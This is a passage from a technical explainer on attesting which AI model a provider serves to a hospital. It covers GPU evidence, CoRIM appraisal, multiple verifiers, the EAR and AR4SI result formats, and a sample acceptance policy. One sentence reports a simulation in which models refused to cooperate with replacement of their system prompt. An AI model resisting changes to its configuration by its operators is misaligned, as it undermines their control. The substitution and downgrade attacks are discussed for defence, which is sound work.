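Receipts can also leak information about patients. Suppose the hospital sends a form with 20 yes-or-no questions about symptoms and no other details. The form can be filled in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways, so someone who obtained the receipt could hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but then only people who have that value can check the digest, so the hospital would have to give the value to any auditor who needed to match receipts with patients' records.

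### Evidence from the GPUs

Triage-1's weights are 400 GB, so Provider A needs at least five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The loader could measure the weights correctly and then send them to a GPU whose protections are off, where the host might read or alter them. The receipt wouldn't show this, because it covers only the CPU. In February 2026, Cyntrisec produced a receipt on a Google server with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that supports confidential computing. The receipt contained only the Intel CPU's measurements, and the GPU's evidence needed a separate check.

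*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines a common format for the missing evidence. Device assignment means giving a protected virtual machine control of a device, such as a GPU or network card, while preventing the host from accessing it. In *Call for adoption*, Smith (2026) asked the IETF's RATS group to decide by 11 September 2026 whether to adopt revision 10 of the draft. According to the draft's IETF status page, the group adopted it, and draft-ietf-rats-eat-da replaced the individual draft after its revision 11 of 25 September.

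The format relies on SPDM, an industry protocol through which a device proves its identity and reports up to 239 measurements of its firmware and settings. Each device gets its own submodule, which contains its measurements, its certificates or both. An optional report describes the device's interface. The virtual machine can obtain this report only once the interface is locked, so that untrusted software can't change it.

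Provider A's server would then combine the evidence as follows:

1. The verifier sends one nonce to the virtual machine.
2. A program there, called the lead attester, passes the nonce to the CPU platform and to each of the five GPUs.
3. The platform and the GPUs return their evidence.
4. The lead attester puts everything into one collection and signs it.

Veraison, the open-source verifier project, has a program called ratsd that works in this way.

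The shared nonce shows that the evidence is fresh, but not that all five GPUs are attached to this virtual machine, since a malicious lead attester could forward the nonce to a GPU somewhere else. The verifier has to trust the lead attester about which GPUs are attached, and can do so only if the CPU's evidence shows that the lead attester is the expected program.

The format also makes a GPU's signature over its measurements optional, and the lead attester may check the GPU itself and pass on only the conclusions. A verifier that receives the signature can check it against NVIDIA's keys. Without it, the verifier has to rely on the lead attester. For older devices that can't attest, the format requires only a vendor number and a device number. That may be acceptable for a network card that handles only encrypted data, but not for a GPU that processes patients' messages.

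The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has a competing EAT profile for evidence from devices. The profile specifies which signature algorithm a device must use, whereas Poirier and colleagues only recommend commonly used ones.

None of the claims in the device-assignment profile is specific to AI models. GPU evidence can show that the GPUs' firmware is genuine and their interfaces are locked, but the digest of Triage-1 still has to come from the loader, through RTMR3 or a receipt. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version of the receipt could be packaged with device evidence. For now, the hospital's verifier would have to check the receipt and the GPU evidence separately and find another way to establish that both came from the same server.

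## How a verifier compares the report with the manifest

The verifier for Triage-1 now has evidence from Provider A's server and manifests from the auditor and the hardware manufacturers. Checking that two lists of digests are equal is not enough, because different parties signed different values, some values are ranges, and some statements apply only under certain conditions. Birkholz and colleagues therefore include a step-by-step procedure, the reference verifier, in the CoRIM draft. They recommend it for every verifier that uses CoRIM so that different products interpret the same evidence the same way.

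### The four phases

The procedure builds a list called the appraisal claims set, which records what the verifier knows about the server's actual state. Each entry names a part of the server, gives its values and identifies the key of the party that asserted them.

1. **Validating inputs.** The verifier checks the signatures on the evidence and the manifests. It discards manifests that have expired, that an authorised party has revoked, or that come from a source it doesn't accept. If its policy requires concise tag lists, it also discards every tag that no current list activates. It converts the rest into a common internal form and accepts no more inputs until the appraisal ends.
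2. **Adding evidence.** The verifier enters the server's claims in the set under the server's key.
3. **Matching reference values.** The verifier compares each reference record with the evidence. If they match, it adds a second entry, which repeats the reported values under the key of the reference value provider.
4. **Adding endorsed values.** The verifier checks the conditions of each endorsement. If they all hold, it adds the endorser's statement under the endorser's key. One endorsement can depend on another, so the verifier has to process them in a suitable order.

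The verifier then passes the set to a policy engine, a program that applies its owner's rules to produce a verdict. The draft leaves this step to each verifier, so two verifiers could build identical sets for Provider A and still reach opposite verdicts.

The draft also doesn't specify how to convert evidence, leaving that to other documents. For Triage-1, someone would have to write the rule that turns an entry in the RTMR3 log into a value called "weights-1".

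If a record doesn't match in the third or fourth phase, the verifier adds nothing and moves on to the next record. Revision 12 introduced a stricter rule that the whole appraisal fails if a record matches but the verifier can't validly add it. This happens, for example, if none of the keys in a matching key record passes verification, or if adding a record would make two components depend on each other.

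### Why each claim has an author

Provider A supplies the reference values for its own operating system, so the verifier has to accept manifests that Provider A signs. Suppose Provider A also signed a manifest for an 8-bit copy of Triage-1 and then loaded that copy. The signatures would all be genuine and the digests would match. The only sign of the substitution would be Provider A's key, instead of the auditor's, in the entry confirming the model. The set records the key, so the policy can require the auditor's key for the model and accept Provider A's for the operating system.

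Revision 12 of the draft still contains an authors' note to check where in the procedure the verifier should compare keys.

The verifier leaves out any reference value that matches nothing in the evidence, because the set describes the server's actual state, not its possible states. All the entries are supposed to be true together, so if the auditor accepted two versions of the inference engine and the verifier added both records, the set would show Provider A running both. For the same reason, when a value does match, the verifier copies it from the evidence. If a manifest gives a minimum security version of 8 and the server reported 11, the set should contain 11.

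### The matching rules

A reference record matches only if every value in it has a match in the evidence. The verifier ignores anything in the evidence that isn't in the record, so one manifest can cover every server that runs Triage-1, even if each server's evidence includes its own serial number. But the verifier would also ignore a setting that the auditor hadn't thought to list.

The draft is unclear about what happens to unlisted values after a match. In one passage, the verifier copies the whole list of reported values under the reference value provider's key. The auditor would then appear to have confirmed a setting that was not in its manifest. Another passage refers to copying only the matched claims, which is safer.

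The rule for comparing two values depends on their type, as Birkholz (2026) sets out in the draft's July revision.

| Type of value | When it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version name | Only if the two are equal | "2.1" doesn't match "2.2" |
| Security version number | If the two are equal, or the reported number is at least the minimum | A minimum of 8 accepts 11 |
| Digest | If the two sides share a hash algorithm and agree on every algorithm they share | SHA-256 alone never matches SHA-384 alone |
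| Integer range | If the reported number, or the whole of a reported range, lies inside it | 1 to 1024 accepts 800 |
| Registers | If every register in the manifest is in the evidence and has a matching digest | A manifest can list RTMR3 and omit the others |
| Bytes with a mask | If the bits selected by the mask are equal | A manifest can check one status bit and ignore the rest |

A verifier can check only whether two version names are equal, because version names generally have no defined order. The auditor therefore can't use a version name in the manifest to specify "engine 2.1 or later". The auditor could instead use a security version number, if the engine has one, or write a separate record for each accepted version.

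Separate records are also the basic way to express a set of allowed values, and any one of them can match. A profile can instead define its own type of set, with a rule for comparing it. A verifier that can't determine which rule applies to a value must treat the value as a mismatch.

The manifest and the report may use different hash algorithms. Suppose the auditor's manifest gives a SHA-256 digest for the tokenizer and Provider A's server reports only SHA-384. With no algorithm in common, the verifier can't compare the digests and treats them as a mismatch, even if the files are identical. The auditor can avoid this problem by listing both digests in the manifest, so that the server may report either.

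If the server also reports both digests, both must match. This prevents a downgrade attack, in which an attacker exploits the weaker of two algorithms. If one match were enough, an attacker who could construct files with a chosen SHA-256 digest could pass off an altered tokenizer, even though its SHA-384 digest was wrong. But if the manifest and the report use different names for the same algorithm, and the verifier doesn't recognise them as equivalent, it never compares those two digests. Errors in algorithm numbers, like those in the profile for AI agents, could therefore weaken this check as well as cause false mismatches.

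### Appraising Provider A's server

Suppose that somebody has written a profile for AI models, and that the auditor has rebuilt Provider A's start-up image from source code and signed a manifest for it. The verifier has checked the nonce and all the signatures. The second and third phases then produce these entries:

| Part of the server | What the evidence reports | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
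| CPU firmware | Security version 11, debug mode off | Chip manufacturer |
| Start-up image, including the loader | One digest | Auditor |
| Inference engine | One digest, and weights held at 16 bits | Auditor |
| Triage-1 | Seven digests and five settings | Auditor |

The set now has eight entries, four from the server and four that confirm them. In the fourth phase, the verifier finds a conditional endorsement stating that the auditor tested this engine with this model. Its conditions hold, so the verifier adds a ninth entry.

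The policy for Triage-1 could require the chip manufacturer's key for the firmware, the auditor's key for the other three parts, and the endorsement of the combination. Provider A's server meets these requirements. The policy engine can add its own conclusion to the set under the verifier owner's key, for example that the server is fit to receive patients' details.

Auditors can easily overlook the requirement for the start-up image because they are mainly interested in the model, but the model's digest is only as reliable as the loader that reported it. A manifest can record that Triage-1 depends on the loader. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that later phases confirm the loader's evidence before treating the model as trustworthy.

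In Birkholz's worked example, a manufacturer accepts two versions of a device's firmware, and a certifier has certified one of them. The device reports the certified version. The final set has three entries: the device's report, the manufacturer's confirmation and the certification number. It does not include the other firmware version.

### Four appraisals that fail

Suppose the server reports an unknown digest for the third weight file. The record for Triage-1 needs all 12 values to match, so the verifier adds nothing under the auditor's key. The server's own report stays in the set, and a poorly written policy that checked only that a model digest was present would accept it. The verifier can conclude that the auditor's manifest doesn't cover this configuration, and it can compare the values one at a time to find that only the third file differs. It can't tell whether Provider A loaded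 a harmful model or saved the file again with a different note in its header.

An endorsement could make this failure harder to notice. CoRIM's simplest endorsement applies to every component with a given name, regardless of its digests. If the auditor used it to state that Triage-1 had passed its tests, the verifier would add the statement for any server that reported a model called Triage-1, including this one. A conditional endorsement that lists the approved digests avoids the problem.

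In the second case, Provider A serves exactly the files the auditor approved, but the auditor has since withdrawn its approval because the model underrates chest pain. If the auditor has removed the Triage-1 tag from its current list, the verifier discards the tag in the first phase and has nothing to compare with the evidence. The set then contains only the server's report, as it would for an unknown model. The verifier can conclude that no current approval covers these files, but it would need a record of discarded tags to determine that the auditor had approved them and later withdrew that approval. Birkholz calls it critical that appraisals be auditable and reproducible, which is another reason to keep such a record.

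The auditor could make the reason explicit by publishing a conditional endorsement that attaches a warning to the old digests. The verifier would then find the warning in the set when applying the policy and could report it to the hospital. The policy should still require a current approval, because a verifier that hasn't received the warning can't apply it. A withdrawal that arrives during an appraisal doesn't take effect until the next appraisal.

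In the third case, the weights are correct but Provider A has added a line to the system prompt. The auditor's manifest puts the model files and the prompt in one record, so the changed prompt stops the whole record from matching. Nothing in the set then shows that the auditor recognises the weights. The verifier can conclude that Provider A isn't running the approved combination.

The auditor could instead treat the model files and the prompt as two components, each with its own record. The set would then show that the auditor confirms the weights but not the prompt, so Provider A's engineers would know where to look. The hospital could also set different rules for different uses, such as accepting an unapproved prompt in a test system. But a policy that checked only the weights would accept the altered service, so the policy has to require both records. Under either arrangement, the verifier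 cannot judge whether the new line is dangerous or corrects a spelling mistake.

In the last case, the verifier belongs to the chip manufacturer and has no reference values for any model. It confirms that the processor is genuine, its firmware is recent and debug mode is off. It may also find a model digest in the evidence, but it can only record that the server reported it. The verifier can conclude that the hardware is in a good state, but it can't determine whether the model is Triage-1. Its result should state this limit, because a hospital that saw only "verification passed" might assume that somebody had checked the model.

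### When several parties hold the reference values

One response is to give all the reference values to a single verifier, but the owners of those values may refuse. Suppose Triage-1's developer had kept the weights private and Provider A rented its servers from a cloud operator. The chip manufacturer would know the firmware values, the cloud operator the start-up image, and the developer the digests of the weights. Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues note in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (2026) that a supplier may not want to reveal its reference values or when they change. A single verifier would also have to keep up with every new type of component, which may cost too much.

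Their draft instead describes how several verifiers can share the work, but it doesn't define the messages between them. The RATS group has adopted the draft, and revision 00, from May 2026, was due to expire on 6 November 2026.

In the hierarchical arrangement, one lead verifier coordinates the others:

1. The lead verifier receives all the evidence, checks any signature on the whole collection and confirms that the evidence is fresh.
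2. It divides the evidence into parts and sends each one to the verifier that can appraise it. For Triage-1, these would belong to the chip manufacturer, the cloud operator and the developer.
3. Each of them compares its part with its own reference values and returns a signed partial result.
4. The lead verifier checks the signatures on the results, applies its own policy and signs a combined result.

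The lead verifier needs a list of the keys it accepts from each component verifier, and each component verifier needs the lead verifier's key. If part of the evidence has no signature of its own, the lead verifier must sign it before forwarding it, so that the recipient can detect changes made in transit. The lead verifier must also send the nonce with the evidence, and each result must include it, because otherwise a dishonest component verifier could return an old result.

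The overall conclusion can be false even when each verifier's result is correct. Suppose Provider A combined platform evidence from one server with model evidence from another server that was running Triage-1. The chip manufacturer's verifier would correctly approve the platform and the developer's would correctly approve the model, but neither would detect that the evidence came from two machines. Richardson (2025) separates examining each component from examining how the components fit together. In a proposal to add lead verifiers to Veraison, the GitHub user thomas-fossati assigns the lead verifier every check on the collection as a whole. For Triage-1, the lead verifier would have to confirm that the key that signed the model's evidence belongs to software in the attested TEE, and that the GPUs are attached to the same virtual machine.

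The lead verifier also has to detect when a part is missing. In the profile for AI agents, Messous makes it optional for the lead verifier to send the models' evidence to a verifier with a model catalogue. A lead verifier that skipped this step could combine favourable results for the TEE and the agent even though neither result covers the weights. The policy for Triage-1 should therefore name each part and require a result for it.

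A compromised lead verifier could approve any server or leak the evidence it receives. Deshpande and colleagues call it a single point of failure and require it to keep its keys in a secure environment. Their cascaded arrangement has no lead verifier. Each verifier appraises the part of the evidence it is equipped to handle, then passes the evidence and the results so far to the next. This doesn't necessarily reduce the trust required, because the hospital has to trust every verifier in the chain not to drop evidence or insert a false result.

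### What Veraison can do so far

Veraison, a Linux Foundation project, includes a command-line tool, libraries for reading and writing CoRIM files, and a separate library that carries out the appraisal. In July 2026, Birkholz listed the project as "alpha" and compatible with revision 06 of the draft. NVIDIA uses the libraries to generate manifests for its network devices. As of July 2025, users had to install a special compatibility version of the command-line tool to open those manifests.

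The project page for Veraison's appraisal library, *cover* (short for "CoRIM verifier"), describes it as a proof of concept that attempts to follow revision 08. The library builds the claims set through the fourth phase, applies a policy written in Rego, a policy language, and produces a verdict in EAR format. It supports only evidence from Arm's protected environments. To appraise Provider A's server, which uses Intel's TDX, somebody would have to add support for Intel's evidence and then write a profile for the model.

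No public demonstration seems to show Veraison, or any other CoRIM verifier, comparing a model's digest from hardware evidence with a signed manifest. Tsyrulnikov's demonstration on Amazon's Nitro checks receipts that contain a model digest, but proving that a TEE was used requires checking only the platform and the signing key.

The nearest experiment is in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), which simulates organisations whose AI agents send one another requests. It uses neither CoRIM nor a TEE. Before an agent acts, software compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions. Without this comparison, every attempt to swap the model succeeded, but 27% of the attempts to replace the system prompt failed, because the model refused to cooperate. With the comparison, every attempt of both kinds failed.

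These results show that the comparison works when the report is accurate. In the simulation, the same process measured the agent and checked the measurements, with no signed report in between. Nguyen and Husain therefore didn't test the case that worries the hospital, in which an agent falsifies its report about its model.

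## The standard formats for attestation results

An appraisal of Provider A's server produces dozens of facts about firmware, images and digests, but the hospital's triage software can only send the patient's details, refuse, or restrict the connection. It doesn't need register values to choose between these. If the hospital added a second provider with AMD processors instead of Intel's, the evidence would have different fields, and a verifier from another company might use different terms for the same fault.

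Voit and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect relying parties to learn every vendor's format. Their draft, AR4SI, defines a common vocabulary for verdicts. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message, called an EAR, that carries a verdict in this vocabulary. Revision 10 of AR4SI dates from 18 May 2026 and revision 04 of EAR from 26 May. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page lists newer revisions, AR4SI 11 from 30 October and EAR 06 from 19 November. Both are still working-group drafts, so the values and field names in revisions 10 and 04 may change.

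### Eight categories and four tiers

AR4SI divides trustworthiness into eight categories. The verifier reports one number for each category that applies, and Voit and colleagues call these numbers together a trustworthiness vector.

| Category | What the verifier examines | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instance-identity | The unique key of this particular attester | 2: recognised, not known to be compromised | None defined | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: unrecognised |
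| configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities | 2: approved settings; 3: no known vulnerabilities | 32: known vulnerabilities; 36: some relevant settings unavailable | 96: unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| executables | Files, scripts and other objects in memory | 2: only approved objects, during and after start-up; 3: only approved executables, during start-up | 32: recognised objects, some with known flaws; 33: unrecognised objects | 96: objects known to be bad |
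| file-system | Chosen directories on disk | 2: only approved files | 32: unrecognised files | 96: files known to be bad |
| hardware | Hardware and firmware | 2: genuine | 32: genuine, with known vulnerabilities | 96: recognised but untrustworthy; 97: unrecognised |
| runtime-opaque | Who else can see the attester's memory | 2: encrypted inside a TEE | 32: hidden from other programs but not from the machine's operator | 96: unacceptably visible |
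| storage-opaque | Protection of stored secrets | 2: encrypted with keys that never leave the hardware | 32: encrypted without such keys | 96: unencrypted |
| sourced-data | Data from other systems | 2: all from systems that passed attestation | 32: from unattested systems, or ones with warnings | 96: from contraindicated systems |

Each value is a whole number from −128 to 127, which fits in one byte. The range it falls in determines its tier. Positive numbers are for standard values, and most negative numbers are for codes that a verifier's developer can define privately.

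| Tier | Standard values | Private values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 and −1 | None | The verifier makes no assertion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier vouches for this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

In the first tier, 0 means that the evidence was insufficient, 1 that it contained parts the verifier couldn't evaluate, and −1 that the verifier malfunctioned. A few values have the same meaning in every category. For example, 99 means that a cryptographic check of the evidence failed.

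For each category, the verifier reports a contraindicated value if one applies, otherwise a warning, and otherwise an affirming value. Within a tier, it prefers a standard value to a private one. Suppose Provider A's inference engine has a known flaw, which is a standard warning of 32. The verifier also finds a program that copies messages, for which the verifier's developer has defined the private code −100. The verifier reports −100 for executables. Even if the hospital's software doesn't recognize that code, it can use the code's range to classify the result as contraindicated. The software won't receive the warning about the engine until someone removes the other program and the verifier appraises the server again.

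Voit and colleagues deliberately keep the vocabulary small. If there were many similar categories, verifiers would support different ones, and each relying party would have to reconcile them. The draft therefore defines a value only if it could change what a relying party does. Its definitions are explicit because, without clear guidance, verifiers would append raw data instead of making hard decisions, and most relying parties couldn't interpret that data.

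The standard values leave out detail. A value of 33, for example, shows that the verifier found something unrecognised in memory, but not whether it was a log-rotation script or a different model. The verifier can attach supporting information, which Voit and colleagues recommend linking to a particular value, but the format of that information again varies between verifiers.

A relying party also needs to know the type of TEE. On a protected virtual machine, encrypted memory is part of the design, so the verifier may leave out the runtime-opaque claim and the relying party should assume it. A server with only a TPM security chip can't offer that protection, so a relying party would be right to reject a runtime-opaque claim about it.

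### The fields of an EAR

An EAR is an Entity Attestation Token, in JSON or CBOR, with the verifier's signature. Its outer level describes the result as a whole.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | Yes | A fixed identifier for the format, which ends in "04" in revision 04 |
| iat | Yes | The time of issue |
| exp | No | The time after which nobody may accept the result |
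| ear_verifier_id | Yes | The verifier's developer and software build |
| submods | Yes | One appraisal for each part of the system, under a label that the verifier chooses |
| ear_status | No | One tier for the whole system |
| eat_nonce | No | The requester's nonce, which shows that the result is fresh |
| ear_raw_evidence | No | The complete evidence, for auditors or other verifiers |
| ear_device_topology | No | A map of which parts belong to which others |

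Each appraisal inside submods has fields of its own.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ear_status | Yes | One tier for this part |
| ear_trustworthiness_vector | Yes, unless the requester asks the verifier to omit it | The AR4SI values |
| ear_appraisal_policy_ids | No | The policies that the verifier applied, in order |
| eat_nonce | No | The nonce from the evidence, which shows that the evidence is fresh |
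| ear_attester_claims | No | Values copied from the evidence |
| ear_verifier_claims | No | Facts that the verifier added during the appraisal |
| eat_profile | No | The profile that defines any extra fields in this appraisal |

Both levels can also hold extensions. A part's status can be no better than the worst value in its vector, and the overall status can be no better than the worst status among the parts. The verifier may set either status lower.

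A result for Provider A's server could look like this. The addresses, the model profile and the last block of the model's entry are invented.

```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:ietf.org,2026:rats/ear#04",
  "iat": 1780304400,
  "exp": 1780304700,
  "eat_nonce": "q83vASNFZ4k=",
  "ear_verifier_id": {
    "developer": "https://verifier.example",
    "build": "2.3"
  },
  "ear_status": "affirming",
  "submods": {
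    "platform": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "instance-identity": 2,
        "configuration": 2,
        "executables": 3,
        "hardware": 2
      },
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": [
        "https://verifier.example/platform/7"
      ],
      "eat_nonce": "EDJUdpi63P4=",
      "ear_veraison_key_attestation": {
        "akpub": "MFkwEwYH..."
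      }
    },
    "triage-model": {
      "eat_profile": "https://audit.example/model-result/1",
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "configuration": 2,
        "executables": 2
      },
      "ear_appraisal_policy_ids": [
        "https://verifier.example/model/4"
      ],
      "eat_nonce": "EDJUdpi63P4=",
      "https://audit.example/model": {
        "name": "Triage-1",
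        "manifest": "triage-1-approval",
        "approved-by": "Example Audit Ltd",
        "runs-on": "platform"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The verifier issued this result at 09:00 UTC on 1 June 2026, and it expires five minutes later. The field that starts with "ear_veraison" is an extension that the Veraison project defined for its own verifier. It holds a public key that the verifier has confirmed belongs to the attester.

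### Where a model's weights fit

None of AR4SI's categories mentions a model. The closest is executables, because its definition covers files and other objects in memory as well as programs. A verifier that has checked only Provider A's start-up image should report 3 for this category, since the loader reads the weights later, while one that has also compared the weights with the auditor's manifest could report 2. Both values are in the affirming tier, so software that reads only the tier can't determine whether the verifier checked the model.

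If the weights and the inference engine share one executables value, the hospital can't tell which caused a problem. The separate "triage-model" entry avoids this, but it stretches the format slightly, because EAR provides one entry for each attester and the weights don't attest to anything. An unrecognised model also gets only a warning. If Provider B served its 8-bit copy from a TEE, the verifier would probably report 33, and a policy that refused only contraindicated results would accept the copy.

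The sourced-data category rates the system that supplied the data, not the data itself, so it doesn't show whether a server downloaded the right weights. If Provider A loaded exactly the approved files from an ordinary storage server, the best possible value would be 32, a warning. If an attested storage server in good condition supplied the wrong model, the value could be 2. The category better suits documents that a system retrieves while it runs.

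Two other categories cover part of the problem. File-system describes what is on the disk, which may differ from what the loader put in memory. Configuration can reasonably include the system prompt and the temperature, since a value of 2 means the settings are known and approved. Its other values concern security vulnerabilities, so they don't fit a prompt that only makes the advice worse.

An extension could describe the model directly. The vector in revision 10 allows only eight categories, so the extension has to go elsewhere in the EAR until a later document adds a ninth. Private extensions use numbers below −65536 in CBOR and names in JSON, preferably names based on something like a web domain. Fossati and colleagues recommend registering any claim that several applications will use. An extension may not change the meaning of the standard fields.

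For Triage-1, the executables value records that the verifier approves of the model, but a model approved for translating letters would have an identical vector. The hospital needs to know which model the verifier approved, so the extension names the manifest and the auditor. Voit and colleagues treat identity as separate from trustworthiness and leave the definition of particular identities to later documents. EAR has no standard field for a model's identity.

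### A workload that nobody appraised

One example in the EAR draft describes a server with Arm's protected environments. The attestation result has one entry for the platform and another for the "realm", the protected virtual machine that runs the customer's software. Both have the status "affirming". The platform's vector includes a value for executables, but the realm's vector contains only instance-identity, so the verifier recognised the realm but made no claim about the software in it. Fossati and colleagues explain that the verifier may not have reference values for that software, and they leave the relying party to finish the appraisal.

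The status rule permits this because a missing value doesn't count as a bad one. Neither draft specifies where "none" ranks among the tiers. Its numeric code is 0, below the 2 for "affirming", so a program that treated the highest code as the worst would ignore every category the verifier hadn't assessed.

The chip manufacturer's verifier, which has no reference values for any model, could issue the same kind of result for Provider A's server. It would recognise the virtual machine's key and mark an entry labelled "triage-service" as "affirming", regardless of which weights the server had loaded.

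A hospital could easily overlook the gap. Fossati and colleagues include a sample policy for relying parties that checks the verifier's signature and whether the status is "affirming". A comment in the policy marks where the developer can add conditions on the vector. The policy doesn't check the nonce or the expiry time.

The drafts also differ on what a missing category means. In AR4SI, it means that the category doesn't apply to the evidence. In EAR, it can also mean that the verifier lacked information. Reporting 0 instead wouldn't help, because under AR4SI relying parties are to treat 0 and a missing value alike. The clearest choice for the chip manufacturer's verifier would be to report 1 for executables, since the evidence contained a model it couldn't evaluate. It could also lower the entry's status to "none", so that software reading only the status would detect the problem.

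If the verifier copied the model's digests into ear_attester_claims, the hospital could finish the appraisal itself. The hospital would then need the auditor's manifest and software to compare the digests with it, and would in effect be running a second verifier.

### Ignoring or rejecting unknown claims

EAR requires receivers to ignore any claim they don't recognize. If the hospital's software is older than the model extension, it will skip the block that names Triage-1. If the software also has no rule for the label "triage-model", it can use only the verdict on the platform. The Attested Inference Receipt has the opposite rule, and CoRIM is similarly strict about profiles.

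Ignoring unknown claims makes sense for a message with many readers. Provider A might show one stored result to a thousand hospitals, which update their software at different times. The verifier can add a field for one hospital, and the other 999 can still use the result.

Ignoring a claim is dangerous because it may limit the claims that a program does read. Suppose a verifier added the claim "approved for testing only" to an otherwise affirming result. Software that ignored the claim would send real patients' details to a test system. If the software rejected the result instead, it would stop and somebody would investigate. This matters more for a receipt, because a receipt is evidence, and a verifier shouldn't evaluate evidence that it can only partly interpret.

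EAR's rule is reasonably safe as long as an unread extension could only have given the relying party more reason to trust the system. A verifier should therefore report problems in the standard fields. If it finds the wrong weights, it can set the model's status to "contraindicated" even if no standard category describes the fault well, because EAR allows the status to be lower than the vector implies. This doesn't help if nobody checked the model. To cover that case, the hospital's own policy has to reject any result that lacks the extension.

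### What deployed services issue

NVIDIA has run a cloud verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, since July 2023. According to NVIDIA, the service checks a GPU's evidence against reference values and returns signed tokens that other software can use. The tokens follow the published EAT standard. NVIDIA says that one token contains the overall result, which is either true or false, and that each of the others covers a single device.

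Version 3.0 of the format lists 31 claims for each GPU. They include whether the service could fetch the manifests for the driver and firmware, whether the signatures verified, whether debugging was on, and whether the measurements matched. The format has no trustworthiness vector or tiers, and none of the claims in NVIDIA's list concerns an AI model. An early version also listed which measurements had failed to match, but the lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 give only success or failure.

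The meaning of a true-or-false verdict can change when the rules behind it change. NVIDIA's *Releases* records that attestation used to pass when the certificate for a driver's manifest was "on hold", a status the company uses for pre-release drivers. From December 2024, such drivers passed only if the customer opted in. A hospital that stored results from November and January would see "true" in both, even though the rules had changed between them. EAR's list of policy identifiers could record the difference, but NVIDIA's overall token has no equivalent field.

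Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and issues one token with claims about both the CPU and the GPUs. Intel says one request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for the five or more that Triage-1 needs. Intel also says customers' policies can add their own claims to the token, so a customer could in principle add one about a model. Alibaba Cloud's *EAT profile of the remote attestation service*, last updated in March 2026, describes another token based on EAT. Alibaba Cloud puts all the TEE-specific claims into a single text string, which the relying party has to parse separately.

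These services share the outer EAT format but use different vocabularies for the verdict, so software written for NVIDIA's token couldn't interpret Alibaba's. Fossati and colleagues list three implementations of EAR, all Veraison libraries at the alpha or pre-alpha stage.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed an EAR profile for servers that combine Intel's TDX with NVIDIA's GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is meant to let a relying party use several verifiers without writing a translator for each. It is an individual draft, and revision 02 of 19 July 2026 expires on 20 January 2027. Under the draft, the relying party releases secrets only if every component passes. The ear_all_submods_bound field shows whether the verifier has established that the components belong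 together, which would help to detect a provider that combined evidence from two machines.

The sample token in the draft has entries for the CPU platform, the virtual machine and a GPU, but none for a model. The CPU entry has the status "affirming" and a hardware value of 2, even though a later field gives the platform's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. AR4SI defines 32 as genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities, so that value seems a better fit. The profile also puts copied evidence in a field called ear_evidence_claims, whereas revision 04 of EAR calls it ear_attester_claims. A receiver that supports only the EAR name would ignore the profile's field.

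Large models raise another problem because Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Triage-1 is too big for one GPU, so its GPUs have to exchange intermediate results derived from patients' messages. Under the profile's assumptions, those results would have to take a slower route through the CPU.

Standard attestation results for AI models may come from newer work. The IETF lists two individual drafts from late November 2026 on AI inference. One covers attesting which model a server admits and runs, and the other covers tying evidence to an inference result.

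### The hospital's policy

Voit and colleagues suggest that a relying party choose which categories must be affirming and which would disqualify an attester if contraindicated. It should also discard any claim it doesn't accept from a particular verifier. For instance, the hospital might accept the chip manufacturer's judgment of hardware but not of models.

For Triage-1, the hospital's software could send a patient's details only if all of these conditions hold:

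1. **Signature:** the EAR verifies with the public key of a verifier that the hospital trusts for both hardware and models.
2. **Format:** eat_profile names a revision of EAR that the software supports.
3. **Freshness:** the outer nonce is the one that the hospital sent with its request, both entries contain the nonce that it passed to Provider A's server, and the result has not expired.
4. **Rules:** the policy identifiers in each entry are ones that the hospital's staff have reviewed.
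5. **Completeness:** the result has one entry called "platform" and one called "triage-model".
6. **Platform:** the status is "affirming", hardware and configuration are both 2, and executables is 2 or 3. Runtime-opaque is 2, or is absent and the TEE is of a type that implies it.
7. **Model:** the status is "affirming", and executables and configuration are both exactly 2.
8. **Identity:** the model extension is present and names the manifest "triage-1-approval" and Example Audit Ltd.
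9. **Binding:** the extension states that the model runs on the part called "platform".
10. **Destination:** the server at the other end of the connection proves that it holds the private key matching the public key in the platform's entry.

The tenth condition is easy to forget, but without it Provider A could obtain a perfect result for one server and send the patient's details to another.

The result shown earlier meets the first nine conditions if the hospital recognises its key, nonces and policy identifiers. Whether it meets the tenth depends on the live connection. The chip manufacturer's result for "triage-service" fails the fifth condition because it has no entry for the model. Provider B's copy, with an executables value of 33, fails the seventh.

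The sixth condition may be too strict. On the day Intel publishes a firmware vulnerability, Provider A's hardware value could worsen from 2 to 32, and the triage service would stop. The hospital could accept 32 for hardware for 14 days while Provider A installs the fix, as long as the flaw doesn't expose protected memory. It shouldn't accept a warning for the model's executables, because that may mean a different model is answering. Whenever the software refuses, it should return the reason, as Voit and colleagues recommend, so that Provider A's engineers know whether to update the firmware or restore a model file.

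## Tying evaluation and compliance claims to an identified model

The hospital can learn from the attestation result for Provider A's server that Example Audit approved this configuration of Triage-1, but not what the auditor tested or how well the model did. A digest match would look the same for a model that had failed every test. For the exchange to include test results, the auditor has to sign another statement about what it found when it tested these files.

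### From a test report to an endorsement

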